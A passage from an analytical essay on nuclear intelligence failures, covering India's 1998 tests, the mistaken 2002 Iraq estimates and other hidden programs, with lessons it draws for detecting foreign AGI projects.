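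The protest's effect is uncertain. Richelson credits American pressure with stopping the test, but Burr thinks Rao was never going to authorize one, partly because he was ambivalent about nuclear weapons. The State Department's intelligence bureau took a similar view in January 1996, when one of its analysts wrote that it would be "vintage Rao" to let the scientists prepare for a test without authorizing it. If Burr and the bureau are right, Wisner's photograph did less to prevent a test than Washington believed.

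Showing Indian officials the photograph also made it easier for them to hide later preparations. Clark (2021), in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, writes that the Indians asked why Washington thought they were about to test, and that Wisner answered by showing them vehicles and test equipment moving around the site. A protest without evidence would have been easy to brush off, but the photograph gave Indian officials a very good idea of what American analysts looked for, and they could remove it next time. They may also have learned something from the newspaper reports.

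The next prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee of the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), was much keener on testing. He took office in 1996 and authorized test preparations, but his government fell after less than two weeks and the test did not go ahead. That August, Wisner met him to discuss a proposed treaty banning nuclear tests, and Vajpayee asked, "What if we start underground tests?" The embassy told Washington that Vajpayee and his party would favor a test and that American arguments would not dissuade them.

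Other signs suggested that India would not test. Specialists at the Livermore weapons laboratory believed that Indian scientists did not really want to test, because they knew how inadequate their devices were and feared a failure that would set back the program. Burr thinks this view was influential and contributed to the surprise two years later. In November 1996 American officials were also glad to read that Raja Ramanna, a leading figure in the Indian program, had said India's capability did not need testing.

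### What the BJP said, and what Indian officials told Washington

The BJP's position was public in 1998. Its manifesto for that year's election promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons," meaning to bring them into the armed forces. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, Vajpayee said on 18 March, the day before he became prime minister again, that India would use all options, including nuclear ones, to protect its security. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, warned Clinton in a letter on 3 April that India was going to test. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a former ambassador to India, mentioned the letter in an interview with ABC (1998) a few days after the tests, read part of the manifesto aloud and asked why anyone was surprised.

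There were reasons to be less certain than Moynihan. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998), a report for Congress, points out that every major Indian party wanted to keep a nuclear option and that people considered Vajpayee a moderate within the BJP. The party's manifesto promised nuclear weapons but not a test. Pakistan also had an obvious interest in making India look dangerous.

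Indian leaders meanwhile indicated to the Americans that they would do nothing hasty and were conducting a full review of security policy. They gave these assurances when Bill Richardson, the US ambassador to the United Nations, visited New Delhi on 14 April, and again when the national security adviser, Samuel Berger, later met India's foreign minister in Washington. Some of the officials may have believed what they said, since Vajpayee had told very few colleagues about the test. If so, even an American skilled at detecting lies would not have learned of the test from them.

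The CIA had failed to recruit any spy with information about India's nuclear intentions, according to American newspaper reports relayed in Rediff's *Why the CIA failed to detect plans for Pokhran* (1998). India had recently expelled the deputy chief of the CIA's New Delhi station after he tried to recruit the head of Indian counterintelligence.

On 13 April, four weeks before the tests, the CIA completed a paper on the new government's problems and prospects. Richelson notes that it barely discussed nuclear weapons explicitly. Where it did mention them, the paper suggested that a change in policy was not imminent.

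### Hiding the preparations

The Americans knew where India would probably test, so the Indians could not hide the site. Instead, they tried to make it look as though nothing unusual was happening there. Clark describes the measures they took.

| What might have given the test away | What the Indians did about it |
|---|---|
| Heavy equipment moving around the site | Worked at night and returned the machines to their old parking places by dawn |
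| The test shafts | Covered the evidence with camouflage netting |
| Sensor cables | Hid them under sand and local vegetation |
| Nuclear scientists at an army range | Sent them in small groups under false names, supposedly to conferences, and dressed them in fatigues |
| Communications at the range | Used code words, such as "White House" for one shaft and "Taj Mahal" for another |
| Talk within the government | Told very few people, leaving out even senior ministers |

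The cables were the very thing that had puzzled American analysts in December 1995. (Clark takes the code names from an Indian article that appeared in 2018, when a film about the tests came out, so the story may have improved in the telling. The night work and the netting come from The New York Times of May 1998.)

Clark also reports a diversion. The Indians supposedly made a minor anti-aircraft missile test at Chandipur, a missile range more than a thousand miles from Pokhran, look like a ballistic missile launch, and American satellites turned toward it and largely neglected Pokhran. Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the official inquiry, told reporters that he wouldn't give this story much credence. It also fits poorly with the fact that a satellite photographed Pokhran on the last night.

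A satellite picked up clear evidence of test preparations at midnight on Sunday 10 May, about six hours before the explosions, according to a Washington Post report relayed by CBS News. None of the analysts who tracked the Indian program were on duty, because nobody had noticed anything unusual beforehand. They saw the pictures when they came to work on Monday morning. Rediff adds that experienced officers took nearly five hours to arrive and review the evidence, by which time India had announced its success. Pike (1998) reports in *A Major Intelligence Failure* that Berger still had no independent confirmation of the tests on Monday afternoon.

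### Jeremiah's review

George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, asked Jeremiah, a retired vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to find out what had gone wrong and report within ten days. The report is classified, but the CIA released a list of recommendations, and Jeremiah described his findings at a press conference on 2 June 1998.

Jeremiah's main finding was that intelligence officers and policymakers had both assumed the BJP would behave as they would. They expected it to treat its manifesto as Western politicians often treat theirs, dropping the awkward promises once in office. They also couldn't see why India would give up economic benefits by testing. But Jeremiah said the BJP was "dead serious." It had lasted only 13 days in office in 1996 and now led a coalition of 14 parties, so it was in a hurry to do what it had promised. General Groves had made the same kind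 of mistake, known as mirror-imaging, when he projected American methods onto Soviet engineers.

Jeremiah also found that the agencies had far more satellite pictures than people to read them. One analyst was regularly assigned to the Indian test site at Pokhran. Jeremiah's team had ten analysts and three assistants work for about five days, and with hindsight they could piece together signs that something might be going on. But he cautioned that Pokhran had been active throughout the 1990s, so an analyst at the time would have had to recognize that the last few days before the tests were different.

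He recommended that the agencies regularly bring in outside experts, especially when something important changes, such as the election of a party like the BJP. He wanted some to be specialists in the country and others to be specialists in analysis who would challenge the prevailing view. He also wanted the agencies to weigh weapons programs in countries like India more evenly against the "rogue states" when assigning satellite time. Finally, he called for more analysts, with better training, to read the pictures, and for a manager with authority over collection across all the agencies.

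Tenet accepted every recommendation. *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (Davis, 2002) reports that the CIA then made more use of outside experts and of red teams, whose members play the adversary. But the CIA's inspector general wrote in 1999 that pressure to be fast, brief and decisive still discouraged analysts from questioning their assumptions. Richelson finds the diagnoses of 1974 and 1998 "strikingly similar." The WMD Commission, which investigated the errors about Iraq, later named Jeremiah's report among several that had identified many of the same obstacles.

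Best's own evidence also weakens the advice about outside experts. In the May-June 1998 issue of *Foreign Affairs*, Marshall Bouton, a respected scholar of India, wrote that the BJP was unlikely to antagonize the United States by going openly nuclear. Jeremiah said that several other governments he had spoken to had not expected the tests either. An outside panel in April 1998 might therefore have agreed with the CIA. Jeremiah's advice to reopen the question whenever a government changes seems more useful, because it would have required someone to compare the manifesto with what Vajpayee had done in 1996.

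### Concealment, resources or belief?

When Jeremiah was asked how much of the surprise was an intelligence failure and how much was an Indian success, he answered, "About equal." Richelson gave AFP a similar answer. That is probably fair, but the earlier episodes show a little more about what each cause contributed.

In 1995 American analysts detected India's preparations even though officials did not believe that Rao had decided to test. Doubt about India's intentions therefore does not by itself prevent analysts from seeing preparations in the pictures. The biggest difference at the site in 1998 was that the Indians had learned what to hide. Best writes that the agencies still checked Pokhran regularly, though not constantly. Concealment is the most likely reason that these checks led to no warning.

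The checks stayed routine because the agencies thought a test was unlikely. They put no one on watch for the weekend, even though a party that had tried to test two years earlier was back in power and publicly committed to nuclear weapons. If they had thought a test even moderately likely, an analyst could have seen the midnight picture within minutes. The agencies were short of analysts because they had shrunk after the Cold War and had Iraq and other countries to watch. But the United States was spending about $26.7 billion on intelligence that year, and it could have found a second analyst for Pokhran if the subject had seemed urgent.

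It was reasonable to believe that India would not test. India had gone 24 years without a test and had pulled back from one several times. An analyst who predicted "no test" every year after 1974 would have been right until 1998, including in 1995, when evidence at the site suggested a test was coming. The mistake was to keep making that prediction after the person deciding whether to test had changed.

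### Would a warning have stopped the tests?

Jeremiah did not think advance warning would have allowed the United States to prevent the tests. Best says only that it would not necessarily have done so. The satellite picture taken the night before the tests would have given Clinton at most six hours to reach Prime Minister Vajpayee, who had wanted to test since at least 1996.

An earlier warning would have given the United States a better chance of stopping the tests, but probably not a good one. Threatening sanctions would probably have added little, because American law already required them and the Indians knew it. Clinton imposed them on 13 May, the day of India's second round of tests. Pakistan tested on 28 May even though the United States had seen it preparing. In the Northeast Asia Peace and Security Network's *Pentagon Spokesman Daily Briefing May 28* (1998), the Pentagon's spokesman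 said that the United States had monitored the preparations "very, very closely" and that Clinton had been in contact with Sharif about five times. Sharif was under more pressure than Vajpayee because his rival had just tested, but the case shows how little warning can achieve when a leader has strong reasons to go ahead.

Warning might still have been useful in other ways. American diplomats started urging Pakistan not to test only after India had tested, and with a few weeks' notice they could have started before.

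### If a foreign AGI project is already close

India's example is most relevant to a foreign developer that already has the chips, data centers and researchers it needs. Vajpayee's government was able to test on 11 May, less than two months after taking office in March, because nearly all the work was already done. A developer in that position might need only a decision to begin its most important training run, and outsiders might see nothing new being bought or built. An intelligence agency that waits for a sign of the last step could then give very little warning. It would do better to tell leaders how long the last step would take after a decision to take it, as the 1972 estimate did for India, so they can prepare. That estimate would be harder to make for AGI, since nobody knows how much capability is enough.

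Revealing what intelligence agencies know is also likely to make AGI projects harder to track. If Washington finds an undeclared data center by its heat and shows the foreign government a thermal image, that government may shut the site or cool the next one differently. Chip smugglers similarly learn from a public prosecution how investigators caught the defendant. Officials shouldn't keep everything secret, though, because, as Jeremiah said about the 1995 photograph, intelligence has value only when someone uses it. Before revealing a source, they could check whether they have another way to watch the same activity. Afterwards, analysts should stop treating the absence of the old signs as reassuring.

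Declared aims deserve more weight than analysts gave the BJP's manifesto, although some are more informative than others. A company that says it is building AGI may mainly want to impress investors. The BJP also had voters to impress, but Vajpayee had already tried to carry out his policy once and had just gained the power to try again. An analyst can check whether a company or government has tried to act on its aim before and whether it now has the power to do so, and the answers are better evidence than the wording of the promise.

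Denials are harder to use. Clark advises that whenever a government assures Washington it will not do something, analysts should start looking for signs that it will. That would have been good advice in April 1998, as long as analysts treated the denial as a reason to look and not as evidence in itself. Some denials are true, as Iraq's was in 2002 when its government said it had no nuclear weapons program.

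## Why did agencies miss Iraq's program before 1991 and imagine one in 2002?

American analysts had good reason to doubt Iraq's denial in 2002. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had hidden a large nuclear program from them, and they had badly underestimated its progress. They were determined not to make that mistake again, which helped lead them to report a program that no longer existed.

### What inspectors found after the Gulf War

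In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They based this judgment on not having detected a formal, coordinated weapons program, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq. Analysts took their failure to find a program as a sign that Iraq didn't have much of one. (The commission, set up by President George W. Bush and led by former senator Charles Robb and Judge Laurence Silberman, reported in March 2005.)

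UN inspectors entered Iraq after the war, and in early summer 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, confronted Iraqi officials with evidence of enrichment equipment. The officials admitted to a large program. Iraq had been working on several ways of enriching uranium since the early 1980s. By 1990 it had built four experimental centrifuges, two of them with foreign help and imported carbon fiber rotors.

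The agencies had not recognized Iraq's work on electromagnetic enrichment. This method sends electrically charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply, so that they land in a separate collector. The Manhattan Project used it to make uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, but the United States gave it up soon after the war because it was slow and used a lot of electricity. Few people expected another country to revive it forty years later, when centrifuges could do the same work with far less power. Analysts watching for purchases of centrifuge parts would have had little chance of noticing Iraq's electromagnetic work.

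The agencies concluded that Iraq had been "much closer to a weapon than virtually anyone expected." They also saw that Iraq was still hiding things. Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industry, had ordered officials to collect incriminating documents and equipment and hide them from inspectors. Iraq did not declare most of its centrifuge work until after Kamil defected in 1995. Yet the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons after the American invasion of 2003, concluded that the nuclear program had ended in 1991. For four years Iraq was hiding the remains of a program it had already stopped, which from outside looked much the same as hiding an active one.

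### A decade without firm evidence

American estimates of the Iraqi nuclear program in the 1990s were fairly careful. In 1994 the agencies thought that Saddam was determined to rebuild it in secret but had not yet begun. They estimated that once he did, Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough fissile material for a weapon. Their joint committee on atomic intelligence repeated this figure in October 1997. The committee had no firm evidence that the work had begun. But six years had passed since the war, and because the committee could not be certain whether the five to seven years had already started, its estimate was of little use to a president.

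Inspections ended in 1998 after Saddam blocked the inspectors' work, and the agencies lost much of their best information. In 1999 they noted that Iraq now had more opportunity for secret research, though they had no specific evidence of any. In December 2000 they reported that Iraq still did not appear to have taken major steps to rebuild the program.

Nobody in the agencies seems to have considered whether Saddam had given up his weapons programs, at least for the time being. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who had studied an earlier intelligence failure for the CIA, points out in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that nobody outside the agencies did either, including opponents of the war and analysts in the Arab world. He is puzzled that the agencies paid so little attention to Kamil, who told interviewers in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological material and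 that the programs were moribund. The public heard instead that Kamil had described ongoing programs.

The agencies' view began to change in March 2001, when they learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminum tubes. Authorities overseas seized a shipment, and the CIA's lead analyst on the subject quickly concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges. He had worked in the enrichment industry, so his opinion was very influential. His superiors passed his conclusion to policymakers before other agencies had examined the tubes. Jervis writes that the CIA could not easily give up its position after that.

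### What the agencies wrote in October 2002

By the fall of 2002 the Bush administration was moving toward war, and Congress insisted on a National Intelligence Estimate of Iraq's weapons. The agencies wrote it in a great rush. Its declassified *Key Judgments* (2002) and the excerpts released with them contain the main claims about nuclear weapons. The table compares these claims with the dissents and the Iraq Survey Group's 2004 findings.

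| Subject | What most agencies judged | Who disagreed | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstitution, meaning that Iraq was rebuilding its program | Under way since about December 1998 | State Department: no compelling case for a comprehensive effort | No attempt to rebuild after 1991 |
| A weapon using Iraq's own fissile material | Probably 2007 to 2009; 2005 to 2007 much less likely | State Department: declined to give a date | No work on fissile material after 1991, and a steadily declining ability to resume it |
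| A weapon using fissile material from abroad | Within several months to a year of getting the material | State Department: declined to give a date | No progress on weapon design after 1991 |
| Aluminum tubes | For centrifuges, and "compelling evidence" of reconstitution | Energy and State Departments: probably for rockets | Best explained by 81-millimeter rockets |
| Uranium from Africa | Iraq was trying to buy it, but success unconfirmed | State Department: "highly dubious" | No evidence that Iraq sought uranium abroad after 1991 |

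The two sets of dates differ because the agencies thought Iraq could skip the years of building centrifuges if it bought or stole enough fissile material. They attributed the later date to Iraq's inexperience with centrifuges and its difficulty in getting equipment. Adding the old figure of five to seven years to 2002 also gives the range of 2007 to 2009. Counting from December 1998, when most agencies thought the work had started, would have given 2003 to 2005. The agencies may have believed Iraq had achieved little since 1998, but the match suggests that they simply counted the same five to seven years from 2002.

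Apart from the tubes, the evidence for reconstitution was thin. Iraq was trying to buy magnets, balancing machines and machine tools, all of which are dual-use. It was also bringing nuclear scientists back together, and there was activity at some suspect sites. The WMD Commission found mistakes even in this material. The agencies wrote that many workers at a planned magnet factory came from the old centrifuge program, but those workers came from the electromagnetic one, and the sources thought the magnets were probably for missiles. The claim that Saddam was personally interested in the tubes came from a single report by a foreign intelligence service. Two CIA officers who heard the claim at a meeting remembered the conversation differently.

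The agencies admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's programs. They blamed "vigorous denial and deception" and cited what inspectors had discovered after the Gulf War. Their list of judgments, graded by confidence, included the statement that they were not detecting portions of the programs. They treated Iraqi concealment as something they knew, although it was their explanation for how little they had found.

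The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons and thought Iraq was making at least a limited effort to keep up its nuclear skills and equipment. But it refused to "project a timeline for the completion of activities it does not now see happening." That was a better answer than the other agencies' date, which depended on a program they had not shown to exist.

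### Centrifuge rotor or rocket body?

Iraq wanted more than 100,000 of the tubes, according to Albright (2003), and Bush and his senior officials publicly called them key centrifuge parts. The tubes were 81 millimeters across and made of 7075-T6 aluminum alloy. Their purpose was a technical question, and the analysts had samples to examine.

A centrifuge rotor is a tube that spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift toward the wall, leaving more of the lighter, useful ones near the center. At 90,000 turns a minute, the surface of an 81-millimeter tube moves at about 380 meters per second, faster than sound. The metal therefore has to be very strong, and designers want a thin wall to keep the rotor light. A rocket body only has to hold the propellant and withstand the pressure when it burns.

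The new tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in an Iraqi rocket from 1996, including the thickness of the wall. The rocket was the 81-millimeter Nasser 81, which Iraqi engineers had copied from an Italian air-to-ground rocket, the Medusa. Iraq had told the IAEA in 1996 that the Nasser used this alloy. Rocket makers in Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries had used it too.

The army's National Ground Intelligence Center, whose job included knowing about such weapons, nevertheless said in September 2002 that the tubes were "highly unlikely" to be for rockets. It thought the walls were too thick and the manufacturing tolerances (the permitted variation in size) too tight. But its two main rocket analysts didn't know the dimensions of the Nasser 81, although the Energy Department had circulated them within the government in August 2001. The center's opinion made the CIA more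 confident that the tubes were for centrifuges. When a CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications for comparison, the agency refused because it had already made up its mind.

The evidence was more evenly balanced on whether the tubes could serve as centrifuge rotors. The Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that they could enrich uranium, but poorly. A centrifuge built with one would have done only a fifth to a quarter as much work as one of Iraq's prewar prototypes. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of these weaker centrifuges to make enough uranium for one bomb a year, and it was ordering enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The Energy Department pointed out that no country secretly seeking a bomb had ever run so many centrifuges. Army rockets would have been a much more ordinary use for the tubes.

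The Energy Department also thought the tube walls were too thick for rotors. CIA analysts replied that Iraq had built centrifuges with thick aluminum walls before the 1991 war, and that it would now build what it could rather than what was best. This was probably their strongest argument, since Iraq had needed German engineers for its better machines. The Energy Department answered that one of the old designs the CIA cited, by the American physicist Jesse Beams, had never worked beyond a pilot plant.

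The tight tolerances were odd whether the tubes were meant for rockets or centrifuges. The Energy Department conceded that they seemed excessive for a rocket, but they were looser than those Iraq had used for its own centrifuges. Machinists would also have had to modify the tubes substantially before using them as rotors, so it made little sense to pay for such precision first. The department noted that engineers who copy someone else's design often demand more precision than they need. The agencies also thought Iraq was paying a suspiciously high price, up to $17.50 a tube, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for the same tube without the tight tolerances.

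The CIA hired contractors to spin the tubes, and one tube reached 60,000 turns a minute before the estimate came out. Tests in January 2003 seemed to show that the tubes were too weak. The CIA questioned the method, the contractors sent corrected data, and the CIA decided that the tubes could withstand 90,000 turns a minute. The Energy Department didn't accept the correction. Even if the CIA was right, the tests could show only that the tubes would survive in a centrifuge, which every agency already thought possible.

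After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no sign of a program to design a centrifuge with an 81-millimeter rotor. Iraq already had 500 tons of wider aluminum shafts, which would have suited centrifuges better. The group's sources said engineers had tightened the specifications because their rockets were inaccurate and their boss demanded quick results. But this didn't fully explain why Iraq, which had used lower-quality tubes in its rockets before, was accepting them again from its own factories just before the war while still trying to import better ones. The group attributed this mostly to inefficiency and fear of senior officials.

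### Uranium from Niger

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq up to 500 tons of yellowcake, a concentrated form of uranium ore. Iraq already had about 500 tons of yellowcake and low-enriched uranium, but the IAEA inspected it every year, so a secret supply would still have been useful. On 9 October 2002, days after the estimate appeared, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome documents describing the sale. The State Department's intelligence bureau soon doubted that they were genuine. CIA analysts did not obtain copies for months. Before they did, Bush told Congress in January 2003 that the British government had learned of Iraqi attempts to buy African uranium.

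When the IAEA received the documents it recognized immediately that they were forgeries. They contained misspellings and wrong titles, and one referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000," which was a Friday. The CIA withdrew the original reports in April 2003. (British intelligence continued to believe that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, Jervis writes, but did not publish its evidence.)

The CIA and its allies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its program mainly because of the tubes, and they placed little weight on the reports about uranium from Niger. The Energy Department, whose staff included the government's own centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were for rockets but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding, because of the uranium reports and the purchases of magnets and machines. The majority was therefore weaker than it looked, since each side relied at least partly on evidence that the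 other doubted. An Energy Department analyst later told the WMD Commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq wasn't rebuilding.

### How a suspicion became a presumption

In a letter to Bush quoted by the Arms Control Association, the WMD Commission called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments of Iraq's weapons. It faulted them for letting their suspicion that Iraq had kept a program harden until they were in effect asking for proof that Iraq had no such weapons, though it did not blame them for the suspicion itself. During 2002 analysts worried about another surprise like the one in 1991, so they discounted signs that the tubes were for rockets. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a "cover story." Iraq would presumably have said the same whether or not it was true, so the statement should have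 counted for almost nothing either way.

Analysts treated empty searches similarly. Jervis quotes a CIA memo on suspected biological weapons units which argued that years of fruitless searching by UN inspectors "indicate they are well hidden." But finding nothing cannot make a program more likely, whatever analysts assume about concealment. Suppose they think it 70 percent likely that a country has a hidden program, and expect a search to miss a real one 80 percent of the time. A search that finds nothing should lower their estimate to about 65 percent, and five independent searches that find nothing should lower it to about 43 percent. If they assume that the country hides things perfectly, the estimate stays at 70 percent no matter how many searches find nothing.

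Jervis thinks the agencies also failed to collect such negative evidence properly. In early 2002 the CIA told its officers around the world to look for information on Iraq's weapons, which made them more likely to report anything that looked like evidence of them. The reports rarely mentioned sources who might have known about a program but had seen no sign of one. When British intelligence heard of a new German weapon during the Second World War, it avoided this problem by asking its agents questions that did not reveal what it suspected.

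The Senate Intelligence Committee had published its own inquiry in July 2004. In the unanimous conclusions reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the committee found that analysts sometimes built one judgment on another without carrying forward the uncertainty. It also blamed "group think" for the presumption that Iraq had active programs. Jervis objects that groupthink means the pressure to agree within a small, close group, whereas the Iraq analysts were scattered and argued fiercely about the tubes. He is right about the word but perhaps too hard on the committee, because hardly any of the analysts arguing over what the tubes were for questioned whether Saddam still had a nuclear program.

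According to Jervis, Lord Butler's review of British intelligence, also from July 2004, reported that ministers and officials thought "likely" and "probable" expressed different degrees of certainty, while the people who wrote the assessments used them interchangeably. This may have made the British assessments harder to interpret, but more precise wording would not have helped analysts determine what the tubes were for.

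### Did the White House push analysts toward their conclusion?

The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had influenced the estimates, and analysts unanimously told it that they had not changed their judgments for political reasons. However, CNN (2004) reported that members of the Senate committee disagreed on the question, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the change between earlier assessments and the October 2002 estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. The Commission also did not examine how policymakers used the intelligence they received, which Bush had not authorized it to investigate, according to SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*.

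Jervis first suspected political pressure but came to believe that the inquiries were largely right to reject it as the main cause. He compares cases where there was pressure with cases where it was absent or failed. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had active weapons programs. The CIA adopted its theory about the tubes in the spring of 2001, before it faced much pressure. American agencies also resisted repeated pressure from the administration to say that Iraq was working with al-Qaeda. If they had wanted only to please the White House, they would probably have given way on that too.

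These comparisons are good evidence that pressure did not create the belief in Iraqi weapons, but weaker evidence on whether it made analysts too certain. Jervis himself thinks that the political atmosphere discouraged criticism and encouraged excessive certainty, and the Energy Department analyst's remark suggests that some officials were thinking about politics. Jervis quotes a Senate interviewer telling Richard Kerr, who had led one of the CIA's own reviews, that the committee couldn't find anyone who had felt pushed. Kerr replied, "Maybe they are wiser than to come talk to you." Interviews can't settle the matter, because analysts who had given way might not admit it, or even know it.

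Jervis finds the best evidence of political influence in the last months before the war. Inspectors returned to Iraq in the fall of 2002 and found no weapons programs, but neither the American nor the British agencies reassessed their conclusions. Butler's review called this "odd." Jervis suspects that analysts stopped looking at the evidence carefully once they understood that their governments were going to war anyway.

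*Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, makes a different criticism of Jervis. It notes that neither Bush nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, read the whole estimate at the time, and that the campaign for public support for the war began before the agencies wrote it. An honest mistake by analysts therefore can't explain the decision to invade. But Jervis doesn't claim that it does. He thinks Bush would not have changed course after he began moving toward war in the winter of 2001–2, although accurate intelligence might have made it harder to win over Democrats and Secretary of State Colin Powell.

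### Could better analysis have reached the right answer?

Jervis argues that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would not have fundamentally changed their conclusion. Saddam had sought these weapons before and used chemical ones, he had money and trained people, and he obstructed inspectors when cooperation might have ended the sanctions. Later American studies of captured records and officials found that he wanted to appear to have such weapons to deter Iran and stay in power at home, even while he needed to prove to the UN that he had none. Jervis concludes that a responsible analyst could not have said in 2002 that the programs had ended.

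That much seems right, but his argument works better for Iraq's weapons as a whole than for the nuclear program. In December 2000 the agencies did not think Iraq had taken major steps to rebuild that program, and the tubes were the main reason they changed their minds. The WMD Commission concluded that an even-handed reading of the technical evidence should have favored the view that the tubes were for rockets. An agency that read the evidence this way would have lost most of its reason for saying that Iraq was rebuilding the program.

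Two agencies rejected the tubes as evidence of a nuclear program, which allows a rough test of Jervis's argument. The Energy Department still thought Iraq was rebuilding its program, as his argument implies it would, but the State Department's intelligence bureau found the case for a comprehensive program inadequate. The bureau's example is more persuasive, because the Energy Department relied on weak evidence and its analyst admitted being reluctant to dissent before the war. Jervis partly concedes this, writing that if someone else had been the CIA's lead analyst on the tubes, the final nuclear judgment would probably have been close to the State Department's.

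With better analysis, the agencies could therefore have judged that Iraq wanted a bomb but that there was no good evidence of a program to build one. Instead, they judged that Iraq had a program that would probably produce a bomb within the decade. The better judgment would still have been some distance from the truth, but it would have removed their basis for predicting a date, not just lowered their confidence.

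The case for changing the judgment also grew stronger after October 2002. The Washington Post (2003) reported that the IAEA, in a preliminary assessment of 8 January 2003, had found the tubes "not directly suitable" for enriching uranium but consistent with ordinary artillery rockets. Inspectors saw Iraqis using such tubes in rockets, and by the time of the invasion in March the IAEA had exposed the Niger documents as forgeries. According to Butler's review, the inspectors had time to follow up only half of the British leads. Even so, an analyst starting afresh that March would have had much less reason to believe Iraq had a nuclear program than one writing the previous October.

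### If a foreign AI developer goes quiet

Suppose a leading Chinese AI company stops publishing its research and moves its best people to a site that outsiders can't visit. It may be close to AGI, or it may be protecting trade secrets, hiding its use of smuggled chips, or concealing that it has fallen behind. Saddam wanted Iran to think he was stronger than he was, and a company that needs investors has a similar motive. The silence is worth investigating, but before reporting an AGI project, analysts would need evidence that fits one better than it fits the other explanations.

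Secret purchases are also hard to interpret. Iraq bought the tubes through intermediaries, and most agencies took this as a sign that they were for centrifuges. But UN sanctions also prohibited Iraq from importing such material for conventional weapons, so it would have needed intermediaries for rockets too. Similarly, if export controls forbid a company to buy advanced chips for any purpose, smuggling is evidence that it wants the chips but is little evidence of why. It might use them to train a frontier model, to run existing models for customers, or for ordinary scientific computing. To tell these apart, analysts would have to check details, such as how the company connects the chips to one another, against the requirements of each use. The CIA declined to make this kind of comparison between Iraq's tubes and those of the Medusa rocket.

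An agency that has just missed a foreign breakthrough will be especially likely to imagine a project that doesn't exist. It should raise its estimate of what that country can hide, as American agencies rightly did after 1991. But it also has to decide in advance what it expects to see if there is a hidden project, and how many failed searches would make it reconsider. Otherwise it could go on believing in a nonexistent project for as long as American agencies believed in Iraq's.

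## How were other hidden nuclear programs found, and what stayed hidden?

Inspectors learned in 1991 how far Iraq's nuclear program had advanced because Iraq had just lost a war. Other hidden programs came to light in more ordinary ways. An American contractor in Israel reported something an oil executive had told him. The head of Israeli intelligence brought photographs of a Syrian reactor to the White House. North Korea showed a visiting American scientist an enrichment plant at a site that satellites photographed regularly.

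The agencies usually had clues before they found a site. After finding it, they were often still wrong or unsure about its purpose or how far along it was. The table covers eight discoveries in six countries.

| Case | First suspicion | Decisive source | Delay | What remained wrong or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, Dimona reactor | Reports of French cooperation, 1958 | Travelers' reports and ground photographs, 1960 | Nearly three years after work began | Whether Israel had a plant to separate plutonium |
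| China, first test | Soviet nuclear aid in the 1950s | Satellite photographs of the test site, August 1964 | Site recognized two months before the test | The bomb's material and the date |
| North Korea, reactor | Construction seen by the early 1980s | Satellites, then inspectors' samples in 1992 | Over seven years from seeing its potential to calling it part of a weapons program | How much plutonium North Korea had |
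| North Korea, enrichment | Purchases from the mid-1980s | Purchases, then a visit in 2010 | Eight years from the 2002 warning to the visit | Where the plant was and how fast it was growing |
| Libya, enrichment | Dealings of its supplier, A. Q. Khan | Informants and a seized cargo, 2003 | About six years after the first deliveries | Who else had the supplier's bomb designs |
| Syria, reactor | Contacts with North Korea | Photographs from Israel, 2007 | Reactor nearly finished | Where Syria would separate plutonium |
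| Iran, Natanz | Purchases in the 1990s | Intelligence tips and an exile group, 2002 | About two years after work began | Whether leaders would order a bomb |
| Iran, Fordow | Western intelligence, before 2009 | Western intelligence | Found before it enriched uranium | Its purpose, and what survived the 2025 strikes |

### Dimona and the clues in the files

In October 1957 France secretly agreed to supply Israel with a large reactor suited to making plutonium, and work began near Dimona, in the Negev desert, early in 1958. The US government did not work out what the site was until late 1960. Cohen and Burr (2015), in *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project*, think this was probably at least as severe a failure as missing India's nuclear tests in 1974 and 1998. Their case is good, because US intelligence agencies already had much of the information they needed.

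The official inquiry, the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee's *Post-Mortem on SNIE 100-8-60* (1961), went to President Kennedy's office eleven days after his inauguration. The National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed* quotes the inquiry's finding that parts of the intelligence community had information as early as April 1958 that could have alerted them. That month David Bergmann, the chairman of Israel's atomic energy commission, told an American diplomat that Israel was planning an "experimental" reactor. Analysts assumed he meant the small research reactor at Soreq that the United States was providing.

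In June 1959 Norwegian officials told an American atomic energy official that Norway was selling Israel heavy water, which a reactor like Dimona's uses as its moderator. A memorandum about the sale got no further than the middle levels of the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. That summer, "special intelligence" sources, a term that usually meant intercepted messages, reported on the site in the Negev. Analysts discounted the report because other claims in it were demonstrably untrue. Their reasoning was understandable, but somebody could have checked the claim about the site separately.

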